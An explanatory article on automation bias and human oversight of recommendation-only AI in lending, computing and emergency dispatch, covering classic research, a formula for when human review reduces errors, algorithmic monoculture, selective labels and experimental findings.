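# Automation bias and human authority when AI advises on money, computing power and emergency resources

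## What are automation bias and a recommendation-only AI system?

A recommendation-only AI system gives advice, such as a score, ranking or proposal, but a person must carry out the decision. Such systems can rank loan applicants, propose how to allocate a data centre's processors, or suggest which emergency call an ambulance should answer first. Automation bias is a decision-maker's tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount information that contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and it matters wherever a system relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes.

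Suppose the owner of a bakery asks a bank for $40,000 to buy an oven. She fills in a form and shares her account statements, and the bank adds her credit record. A statistical model that the bank's engineers fitted to thousands of earlier loans uses these data to estimate a 9 per cent chance that she will not repay. The bank's managers have set the limit at 7 per cent, so the loan officer's screen shows "decline", with a few reasons underneath. The software does nothing more. The officer opens the file, perhaps phones the owner, and learns that her takings fell last winter because roadworks, now finished, closed the street. The form has no field for this soft information, meaning relevant knowledge that is hard to put into data. The officer then either signs the refusal or approves the loan against the recommendation, which is called an override.

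The decision is his either way, but a signed refusal looks the same in the bank's records whether he spent twenty minutes on the file or four seconds.

A recommendation-only system differs from similar systems in what happens if the person does nothing. In a recommendation-only system, the bakery's application waits in the queue until somebody signs. A system that acts unless vetoed would send the refusal at five o'clock if the officer had not stopped it by then, and a system that acts alone would send it without anyone looking. The same model, producing the same 9 per cent figure, could be used in any of these designs. Human oversight is the general name for arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop an AI system. All three designs can include it, but only a recommendation-only system makes every decision wait for a human act. If the officer signs whatever the screen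 shows, however, the system in practice works like an autonomous one with a delay.

### The errors and their names

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on four years of experiments, Skitka distinguished two errors that automation bias can produce. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. The officer makes this error if he refuses the bakery even though the file contains a note about the roadworks. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If software marks a foundation's suspicious grants, a reviewer makes this error by never opening an unmarked grant and so not seeing that its invoices don't add up.

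Complacency is a state of reduced attention that may not lead to an error for months. The manager of a computing cluster may check the software's proposed allocation line by line in January, find it sound every week, and by June approve it between other tasks without checking it closely.

People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. For example, an ambulance dispatcher might ignore the software's suggestion to send a more distant crew with a clearer road, then accept the same suggestion from a colleague. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) treat algorithm aversion and automation bias as two ways that trust can fail to match how good a system is, and they warn against assuming that people always trust too much.

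Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what a person does with the advice, whatever the motive. An official over-relies on the software if he sends generators to the district at the top of its list after hearing that power there is back on. A cluster manager under-relies on it if he leaves processors with the team that has always had them, even though the software has correctly reported that half of the processors are idle. He may do this because he didn't understand the report or wants to avoid an argument with the team, rather than because he distrusts algorithms.

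Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it implies that a mistake happened because a person relied too much on the machine. They argued that this invites more training or a new procedure to fix it, when several different mechanisms can produce the same mistake. Laboratory evidence gives this objection some support.

### From the control room to the cockpit

The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what was left for human operators in chemical plants and other automated processes. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave people the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. One of these is to watch the automatic system and step in if it fails.

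She gave several reasons why people do this badly. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one in an emergency.

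Bainbridge's most damaging argument is that the operator of an automated system is given "an impossible task". Engineers install the system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its working. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak for the task in the first place, it is not clear how reliable that check is.

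The half-hour limit applies only partly to the bakery case, because a loan officer works through files rather than watching a dial. The argument about checking a superior system applies almost fully. The exception is when the officer has soft information, which he can get by phone. He is then judging with evidence the model lacked, so checking its recommendation is no longer impossible.

Bainbridge also observed that a person who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the steps himself, and gets no practice in thinking. If the operator only passes instructions from the computer to the machinery, she argued, the computer might as well drive a more reliable device instead. She also noted resistance from operators at one plant, where managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual.

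The term "automation bias" developed in 1990s research on pilots. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulated engine fire from Mosier's 1992 work in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later defined the term as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that later writers quote. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, which here means relying on the cue, or its absence, instead of checking the instruments.

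Skitka used a simple flight simulator to test whether the automation caused the errors or people would have missed the same things without it. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges, and they had to respond to 100 events over eight sessions. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It gave correct prompts for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct.

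Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none.

The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. With the aid, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it was silent or wrong. Whether the aid is worth using depends on what those twelve events are, because a net gain of five correct button presses would not make up for mishandling an engine shutdown.

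The students did not overrate the aid, either. It was 94 per cent reliable, and they put it at about 81 or 82 per cent. So they followed a machine that they trusted less than it deserved, against gauges that they knew to be perfect. This is hard to square with the idea that commission errors come simply from an inflated belief in computers. It fits better with a shortage of attention, or of willingness to spend it. (They were undergraduates earning course credit, and one shouldn't lean on the exact rates. The pilots in the engine-fire simulation had better reasons to care.)

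*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, also gives attention a central role. Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey combined them in one model. They found that complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A cluster manager who is also dealing with a broken cooling system, for example, will look less carefully at a proposed allocation. Parasuraman and Manzey also found, as Jovchevski and colleagues report, that bias is greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. This is a problem for recommendation-only systems, because their purpose is to recommend actions.

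Researchers define automation bias differently. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Mosier and Skitka use "automation bias" for both commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (failing to act when the system gives no prompt). The wider definition is more convenient for allocation because a single list can lead to both kinds of error by ranking some claimants too high and leaving others off.

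Divided attention does not fully explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace. They also report work by Skitka's group that helps reconcile the explanations. In an early study, the contradicting evidence was in plain view, and a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted who would obey them. In a 2000 paper, the group found only a fairly weak link. The group's explanation was that vigilance matters far more than such beliefs when the evidence takes effort to find. The loan officer therefore faces a different test when the contradicting evidence is a note on the first page of the file than when it is a fact he could learn only by phoning.

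### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A commission error does not prove bias. Suppose that the bank's software is right about 90 loans in 100 and the officer, working alone, about 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will then disagree on 26 loans. The software will be right on 18 of these and the officer on 8. If he cannot tell which are which, his best policy is to give way every time, and an auditor who looks back will find eight files in which the officer had the correct answer and signed the wrong one. They look like automation bias. They are the price of a sensible rule. (When a human check does reduce errors overall depends on whether he can pick out those eight.)

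Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the advice was available. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction does not meet this condition if nothing on his instruments contradicted it. They call the bias weak when the person never consulted the evidence, which they liken to negligence. They call it strong when the person saw the evidence and followed the system anyway, which they consider a surrender of judgement.

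The test is necessary but does not seem sufficient. The officer in the example had contrary evidence, his own opinion, and he was right to discount it. The deciding question is whether he gave it the weight it deserved. Skitka could settle this in the laboratory by making the gauges infallible, so that nobody had a good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted them. Nothing in a loan file is infallible. The owner's story about the roadworks might be an excuse, and the officer has to judge how far to believe it.

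Jovchevski and colleagues hold that an error is not automation bias if the operator had an unreasonable workload. This is fair to the operator, but Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under heavy workloads, so an investigator who excuses every hurried approval will excuse many of the cases that the concept was meant to explain. If a bank allows ninety seconds for each file, it is probably better to record that the advice went unchecked and to blame the time limit.

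### Formal and effective authority

This leaves open who made the decision about the bakery. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority (also called effective authority), which is effective control over decisions. They were writing about firms, where a director may hold the right to choose a supplier but approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, so that the subordinate in effect chooses. In their theory, control depends on who has the information, and it shifts further toward subordinates when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

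Much of this still holds when software takes the subordinate's place. The loan officer has formal authority over the bakery's loan, but if he signs whatever the software recommends, he has no effective authority over it. Effective authority has moved to the managers who chose the 7 per cent limit, perhaps a year earlier, and the engineers who chose the data, none of whom have heard of the bakery. It would be odd to say that the software has this authority, since it has no stake in the matter and did not choose the limit.

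Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, described how a machine can gain authority without anyone intending it. People's judgement may get worse as they have to oversee more kinds of situation, and past some point their inattention gives the machine what he called "real machine authority". *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) later presented a theoretical model of how an organisation should respond if it wants its people to keep making an effort. In the model, such an organisation becomes more likely to leave the decision with the person and, more surprisingly, to spend less on making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), describing the model, compared the danger to falling asleep at the wheel. This theoretical result doesn't justify a bank making its software worse, but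 it does show that improving the advice can conflict with keeping the person who receives it alert.

How often a loan officer agrees with the software does not show whether the officer or the software controls the decision. An officer who agrees in 97 of 100 cases may have checked every file and found the advice good. To tell, one would need to know what he would have decided on the same file if the software had recommended approval instead of denial. An experimenter can test this by changing the recommendation, but a bank's ordinary records rarely contain the answer.

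### What scarcity adds

Money, computing power and emergency resources are all scarce. Processor hours given to one research group are unavailable to others, and an ambulance on its way to one address cannot respond to another. A wrong recommendation therefore tends to do harm both through what it gives and through what it withholds. The officer also cannot avoid risk by approving every doubtful case, as a doctor might by ordering one more test, because the budget would run out and someone further down the list would go without.

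The people harmed by a wrong refusal often go unnoticed. If a bank lends to a bakery that fails, the loss appears in its accounts beside the loan officer's name, but if it refuses a bakery that would have repaid, the mistake isn't recorded. An experiment that a research group never ran because it had no processors also leaves no record. Emergencies are a partial exception, since someone may well notice that a patient waited too long, though it can be hard to establish that an earlier ambulance would have saved him.

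This matters for automation bias because people correct their trust in an adviser by seeing it fail. Bainbridge wrote that an operator's working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on its effects. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine gets that feedback at once. A loan officer gets it for the loans he grants but almost never for the ones he refuses, so software that recommends refusing too many bakeries can look faultless to him for years. The bank's engineers have the same problem, because when they fit the next version of the model, they will have repayment records only for the loans the bank made.

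## When does a human check on AI advice reduce errors?

A person who reviews AI advice can correct the system's mistakes, but can also overturn advice that was right. Review reduces errors only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, three probabilities determine the result. Call the probability that the advice is right *p*. The reviewer rejects wrong advice with probability *d* (for detection) and right advice with probability *f* (for false alarm). Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision. The final decision is therefore right if the advice was right and the reviewer accepted it, or if the advice was wrong and he rejected it:

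accuracy with review = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

If the reviewer signed everything unread, accuracy would be *p*. Review beats that only if (1 − *p*)*d*, the share of decisions he corrects, is larger than *pf*, the share he spoils. Rearranging gives the condition

*d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose the bank's software is right about 90 loans in 100, so that *p* is 0.9 and the required ratio is 9. A loan officer who rejects half of the wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of the right ones has a ratio of 25, and accuracy rises to 93.2 per cent. If he still rejects half of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 10 per cent of the right ones, his ratio is 5 and accuracy falls to 86 per cent, because in every 100 loans he corrects five decisions and spoils nine.

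The officer in the earlier example was right on 80 loans in 100 by himself. If he always followed his own opinion, *d* would be 0.8 and *f* would be 0.2, a ratio of only 4. Suppose instead that he phones the applicant in each of the 26 cases where he and the software disagree. If he then overrides the software in five of the eight cases where he is right and only two of the eighteen where he is wrong, accuracy rises to 93 per cent.

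Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this "human correction" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They prove that when the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always follows the two when they agree, the pair outperforms either alone if and only if human correction holds. The number of overrides is much less informative. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time and the officer overrides ten loans in 100, final accuracy could be anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent, depending on how many of the overrides are right.

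More accurate software makes the condition harder to meet. At *p* = 0.99 the required ratio is 99. Of 1,000 recommendations ten are wrong, and an officer who catches five of them must spoil no more than four of the other 990 to reduce errors overall. The officer who raised accuracy from 90 to 93.2 per cent would now lower it from 99 to about 97.5 per cent. A review that used to reduce errors can therefore start adding them after a software upgrade, even though the officer works exactly as before.

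When there are more than two options, an official who rejects bad advice must also choose the right alternative. He may see that the software has sent generators to the wrong district, then pick another wrong one. If he chooses correctly half the time, a detection rate of 0.5 counts as only 0.25 in the formula.

### When some errors cost more than others

The formula so far counts every mistake equally. Let *M* be the cost of a wrong recommendation that the reviewer lets through, and *S* the cost of a right one that he spoils. Review then reduces the total cost of errors if

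*d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*) × *S*/*M*

Suppose software marks 1,000 emergency calls as able to wait, but ten of the callers need an ambulance at once. A dispatcher who reviews the calls catches five of those ten (*d* = 0.5) and needlessly upgrades about 20 of the other 990 (*f* = 0.02), so she adds more errors than she removes. But if a missed emergency does as much harm as 100 needless ambulance trips, she prevents harm equal to 500 needless trips and causes only about 20. At these rates, her review reduces total harm if a missed emergency is more than about four times as harmful as a needless trip. To be worthwhile, the review must also outweigh her wages and any delay she causes.

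The consequences are reversed when the software recommends an immediate ambulance. Overriding bad advice avoids an unnecessary trip, but overriding good advice could lead to a death. With the same *p*, the required ratio would be 9,900. An ambulance service could therefore reasonably let dispatchers raise a call's priority freely but make it hard for them to lower one. A single accuracy figure for both kinds of call would not show why the service might treat them differently.

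Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, also argue that people may be worth including even when an AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very undesirable errors. Whether they do needs separate evidence, because a reviewer's average detection rate may not apply to rare cases. Skitka's students each received six wrong instructions and followed nearly four of them on average. But a dispatcher who sees a dangerous recommendation twice a year gets little practice at recognising one, and her employer has few cases from which to judge whether she can.

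### A fixed budget

The formula treats each decision as separate, but under a fixed budget, funding one applicant leaves less money for the others. Suppose a foundation can fund 20 of 100 applicants and exactly 20 deserve the money. The software's list contains 18 deserving applicants and two undeserving ones, so it also leaves out two deserving applicants, making four errors in total.

A reviewer who strikes one of the undeserving names has to give the place to one of the 80 refused applicants, only two of whom deserve it. If he picks one of those two, the errors fall from four to two. If he picks any of the other 78, one undeserving applicant replaces another and there are still four errors. If he strikes a deserving name and adds an undeserving one, the errors rise to six.

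A reviewer needs to be good at both spotting bad awards among the AI's recommendations and finding the applicants who should replace them. A foundation that asks him to check only the recommended awards tests just the first skill, and he may never see the other applications. The same is true of ambulances and processors. A dispatcher who needlessly upgrades a call does little harm only while another crew is free.

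### When many institutions follow one adviser

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound businesses. A sound business that applies to all ten will receive one wrong refusal on average, whether or not the lenders use the same software. The chance that all ten refuse it is one in ten billion if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if they all follow the same software's advice.

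When many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can reduce welfare, even if the algorithm is better than every alternative each decision-maker has. Each bank may be right to buy the best model on the market, but when they all buy the same one, their errors coincide.

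Buying AI models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent them from making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

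Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20 per cent received none.

Using a second AI to check the first also calls for caution. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote.

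In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the danger of exclusion is overstated. If the number of jobs is fixed, whether employers share an algorithm affects who goes without a job but not how many people do. With three candidates and two jobs, one person is left out either way, and if the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person.

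Their argument applies well to a fixed pot of grants or a fixed fleet of ambulances, but less well to the bank with its 7 per cent limit. They acknowledge that a shared algorithm refuses more people where every institution uses a fixed score threshold. A bakery that one lender turns away might get its oven loan from another lender with a different model, without any other borrower having to lose a loan.

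Human review might help here even where it lowers average accuracy. If each of the ten lenders employed an officer like the one who reduced accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent, and these officers made their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten would refuse a sound business would fall from one in ten to about one in 10,000. But real officers may not make their mistakes independently, and the protection disappears if they all defer to the same high-confidence score or read the same misleading credit record.

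### Errors that leave no record

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to another objection to monoculture, that institutions sharing an algorithm explore less. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options and saw results only for the one they chose. A single group that shared all its information failed to identify the better option more often than several groups that learned separately. After an unlucky start, everyone in the single group could abandon a good option and never learn that it was good.

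A lender does not learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases receive an outcome, or label. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to 1983 work on diagnostic tests whose results doctors confirmed in only some patients. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core problem, which is that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

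Suppose a bank's software recommends approving 700 of 1,000 applicants, the officers agree every time, and 637 of the borrowers repay. The software looks 91 per cent accurate, but the bank's records don't show how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. If 30 would have, the software's true accuracy over all 1,000 is 90.7 per cent. If 180 would have, it is 75.7 per cent.

The two cases have very different implications for review, and the bank cannot tell from its own files which one it is in. In the first, the software's refusals are right 90 per cent of the time, so an officer who overturns some of them reduces errors only if they are more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. In the second, the refusals are right only 40 per cent of the time. The required ratio is then about 0.67, so an officer who overturned refusals by tossing a coin would reduce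 errors.

Repayment outcomes can be missing for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses 2012 records from the American lender LendingClub, in which 390,644 applications led to 53,367 loans. Repayment cannot be observed for the other 86 per cent of applications. Mansouri shows that this gap would remain even with unlimited records of the same kind.

An analyst can assume a limit on how much refused applicants differ from approved borrowers and calculate the range of possible errors. If half of the borrowers with a certain profile repaid, and the analyst assumes that the odds of repayment for refused applicants with that profile are between half and twice as high, then between one third and two thirds of them would have repaid. The width of the range depends on the assumed limit, which the analyst cannot determine from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic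 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the decision-maker may have seen things that are missing from the data, which would make the limit harder to defend.

Learning the outcomes of a few well-chosen cases narrows the range faster. Mansouri hid known loan repayment outcomes and then revealed about 16 per cent of them. When the method chose the outcomes most relevant to the largest prediction errors, revealing them removed a median of 61 per cent of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16 per cent when it chose at random. A bank would first have to obtain such outcomes, perhaps by following applicants who borrowed elsewhere or by approving a few doubtful applicants.

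*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes another way around the problem, an experiment that randomly selects the cases in which the human decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. In lending, the groups with and without recommendations should then contain about the same number of people who would repay. Suppose that officers with the software make 637 good loans and 63 bad ones per 1,000 applicants, while officers without it make 610 good loans and 80 bad ones. The officers with the software must have wrongly refused about 27 fewer people per 1,000, even though nobody knows how many they wrongly refused in total. It is harder to compare the officers' decisions with those the software would make alone, because the software would have approved some applicants whom the officers refused, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

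### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. For decisions between fixed options, this shortfall was 0.27.

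The results depended strongly on who was better at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination improved performance by 0.46 relative to the person alone. The formula predicts something like this, because a higher *p* raises the ratio the reviewer must achieve. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a different reason, that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

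Two experiments they describe help to separate these explanations. Both used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate, so the required ratio was about 2.7 in each. People identifying fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People classifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with it. Per 100 cases, people judging reviews spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected, while people classifying birds corrected 17 more than they spoiled. Since the AI was equally accurate in both experiments, the difference must lie in how well people picked out its errors.

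These results are averages across very different studies, and most of the tasks were laboratory tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for research that tests how people learn to work with an AI, including through feedback.

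Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The analysis includes creative work and measures such as speed, so the yes-or-no formula applies to only part of it. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

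Campagner and colleagues collected data that fit the formula more closely, from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts are enough to calculate *d* and *f* for each study.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Wrong advice rejected (*d*) | Right advice rejected (*f*) | *d*/*f* | Ratio required | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
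| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 66% | 20.0% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 29% | 17.3% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 49% | 16.3% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 39% | 9.9% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 63% | 10.4% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 86% | 11.2% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88% |
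| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80% |

Mathematically, the final accuracy must exceed the AI's wherever the ratio is high enough. The clinicians reached that ratio only in the three tasks where they were already more accurate than the AI, and for the X-rays they were only barely more accurate.

Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's efforts to correct it. Their counts suggest that under-reliance on the AI was a bigger problem than too much deference. In those four studies, clinicians who started with a wrong diagnosis kept it despite correct advice 59 to 84 per cent of the time, while those who started with a correct diagnosis gave it up for wrong advice only 9 to 15 per cent of the time. These rates are not a reliable guide to what would happen in a bank, because the clinicians committed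 to an answer before seeing the advice, and five of the seven AIs were simulations.

Researchers can see this pattern only if they record the person's first judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when that judgement already matches the advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately, while others check only whether people do better with the AI than without it. The second approach does not compare people's final decisions with the AI's own recommendations, which is the comparison that matters most for review. If loan officers make fewer mistakes with the software, the bank has a reason to buy it, but still does not know whether the officers improve on its recommendations.

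## Why do people follow wrong AI advice or reject good advice?

Experimenters have tried to change how often people reject wrong advice (*d* in the formula) and right advice (*f*) by varying the effort needed to disagree, what people know about the system, how much time they have and the consequences they face for mistakes. Many of these changes raise or lower both rates together. A more suspicious loan officer, for example, rejects more of the software's bad recommendations but also more of its good ones, so he is not necessarily a better reviewer.

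### The effort of checking

It usually takes more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. If an AI recommends refusing a loan, a loan officer can accept with one click, but he may have to fill in a form or phone the applicant before overriding it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of extra work on 2,784 online workers. Each person looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse gas emissions figure shown with each table was correct. The figures were labelled as the AI's, but the researchers had chosen them to control which ones were wrong. Some participants only had to mark the wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

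Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence of automation bias, but the same participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. A further analysis that took account of participants' characteristics found no difference in accuracy. The extra work seems to have put people off objecting in general, whether or not they had a good reason.

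The extra work might have looked more useful with better software. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, and four of the AI's seven figures were wrong. If nine figures in ten had been right, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by more. A bank whose software is usually right might lose some correct overrides by making officers justify each one, and still make better decisions overall.

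The kind of error mattered much more than the extra work. Participants caught 82 per cent of the figures with a slip such as two swapped digits and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent when they had to apply the reporting rules to see the error. In one table, only 21 per cent accepted a correct AI figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Not knowing the rules therefore led people both to accept wrong figures and to reject a correct one.

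### What people know of the system's record

A system that is almost always right gives people little reason to keep checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. In Spatola's own experiments, described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), people who received direct answers from an AI tended to rely on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong answers, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

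Seeing a system fail can lead people to reject its good advice. Beck and colleagues report that, in a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became averse to it even when it still outperformed humans. An officer who remembers the software refusing one sound business might discount its next ten refusals, even if nine of them are right.

It is less clear how quickly such impressions form. Bengio and colleagues write that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how participants treated the next seven. Three figures may be too few to form an impression. Participants also missed many of the errors, and errors that people don't notice can't lower their trust.

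Kahn and colleagues examined what happens when people only hear about an adviser's record. They compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

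The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with a well-tested adviser and in 4.6 per cent with one still in testing. Among the public, the rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. The cadets' habit of asking how well a system has been tested seems good, but it could not help them here because the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right.

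### Time pressure and workload

Researchers who study doctors often count "negative consultations", in which a clinician gives up a right answer for wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues proposed this measure in their 2012 review of automation bias in medicine. The studies in that review reported rates of between 6 and 11 per cent, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The review also listed possible causes, including inexperience, mental workload and trust in the system, but later studies have disagreed about when each matters.

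Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing.

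In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the cut-off. The experts gave up more than 7 per cent of their correct judgements, because the 560 estimates include images they had already misjudged alone. In 29 other cases, the AI corrected an expert's mistake. On this measure, its advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

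Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who puts an image at 27 per cent one week could easily put it at 23 per cent two weeks later, and no group of experts repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

Time pressure did not make the reversals more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, so Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. But the errors varied widely, and 19 cases on each side are too few to be confident of that.

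There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when rushed. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). An expert who first estimated 20 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 and then answered 30 would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Relying more on the AI when rushed may have been sensible, because it reduced the average error by 3.1 points with the countdown and by 1.8 without it, although the difference between those gains was not statistically significant.

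A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a heavy workload. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases. Spatola argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it reasonable for officials to accept a system's output routinely, and that they become less able to detect errors as they adapt. A timed task with ten images cannot show that gradual decline.

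### Expertise and confidence

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands, from under five years' experience to over fifteen, and reliance fell by about 0.06 from each band to the next. Reliance was also slightly lower when pathologists had been more confident in their first, unaided estimate.

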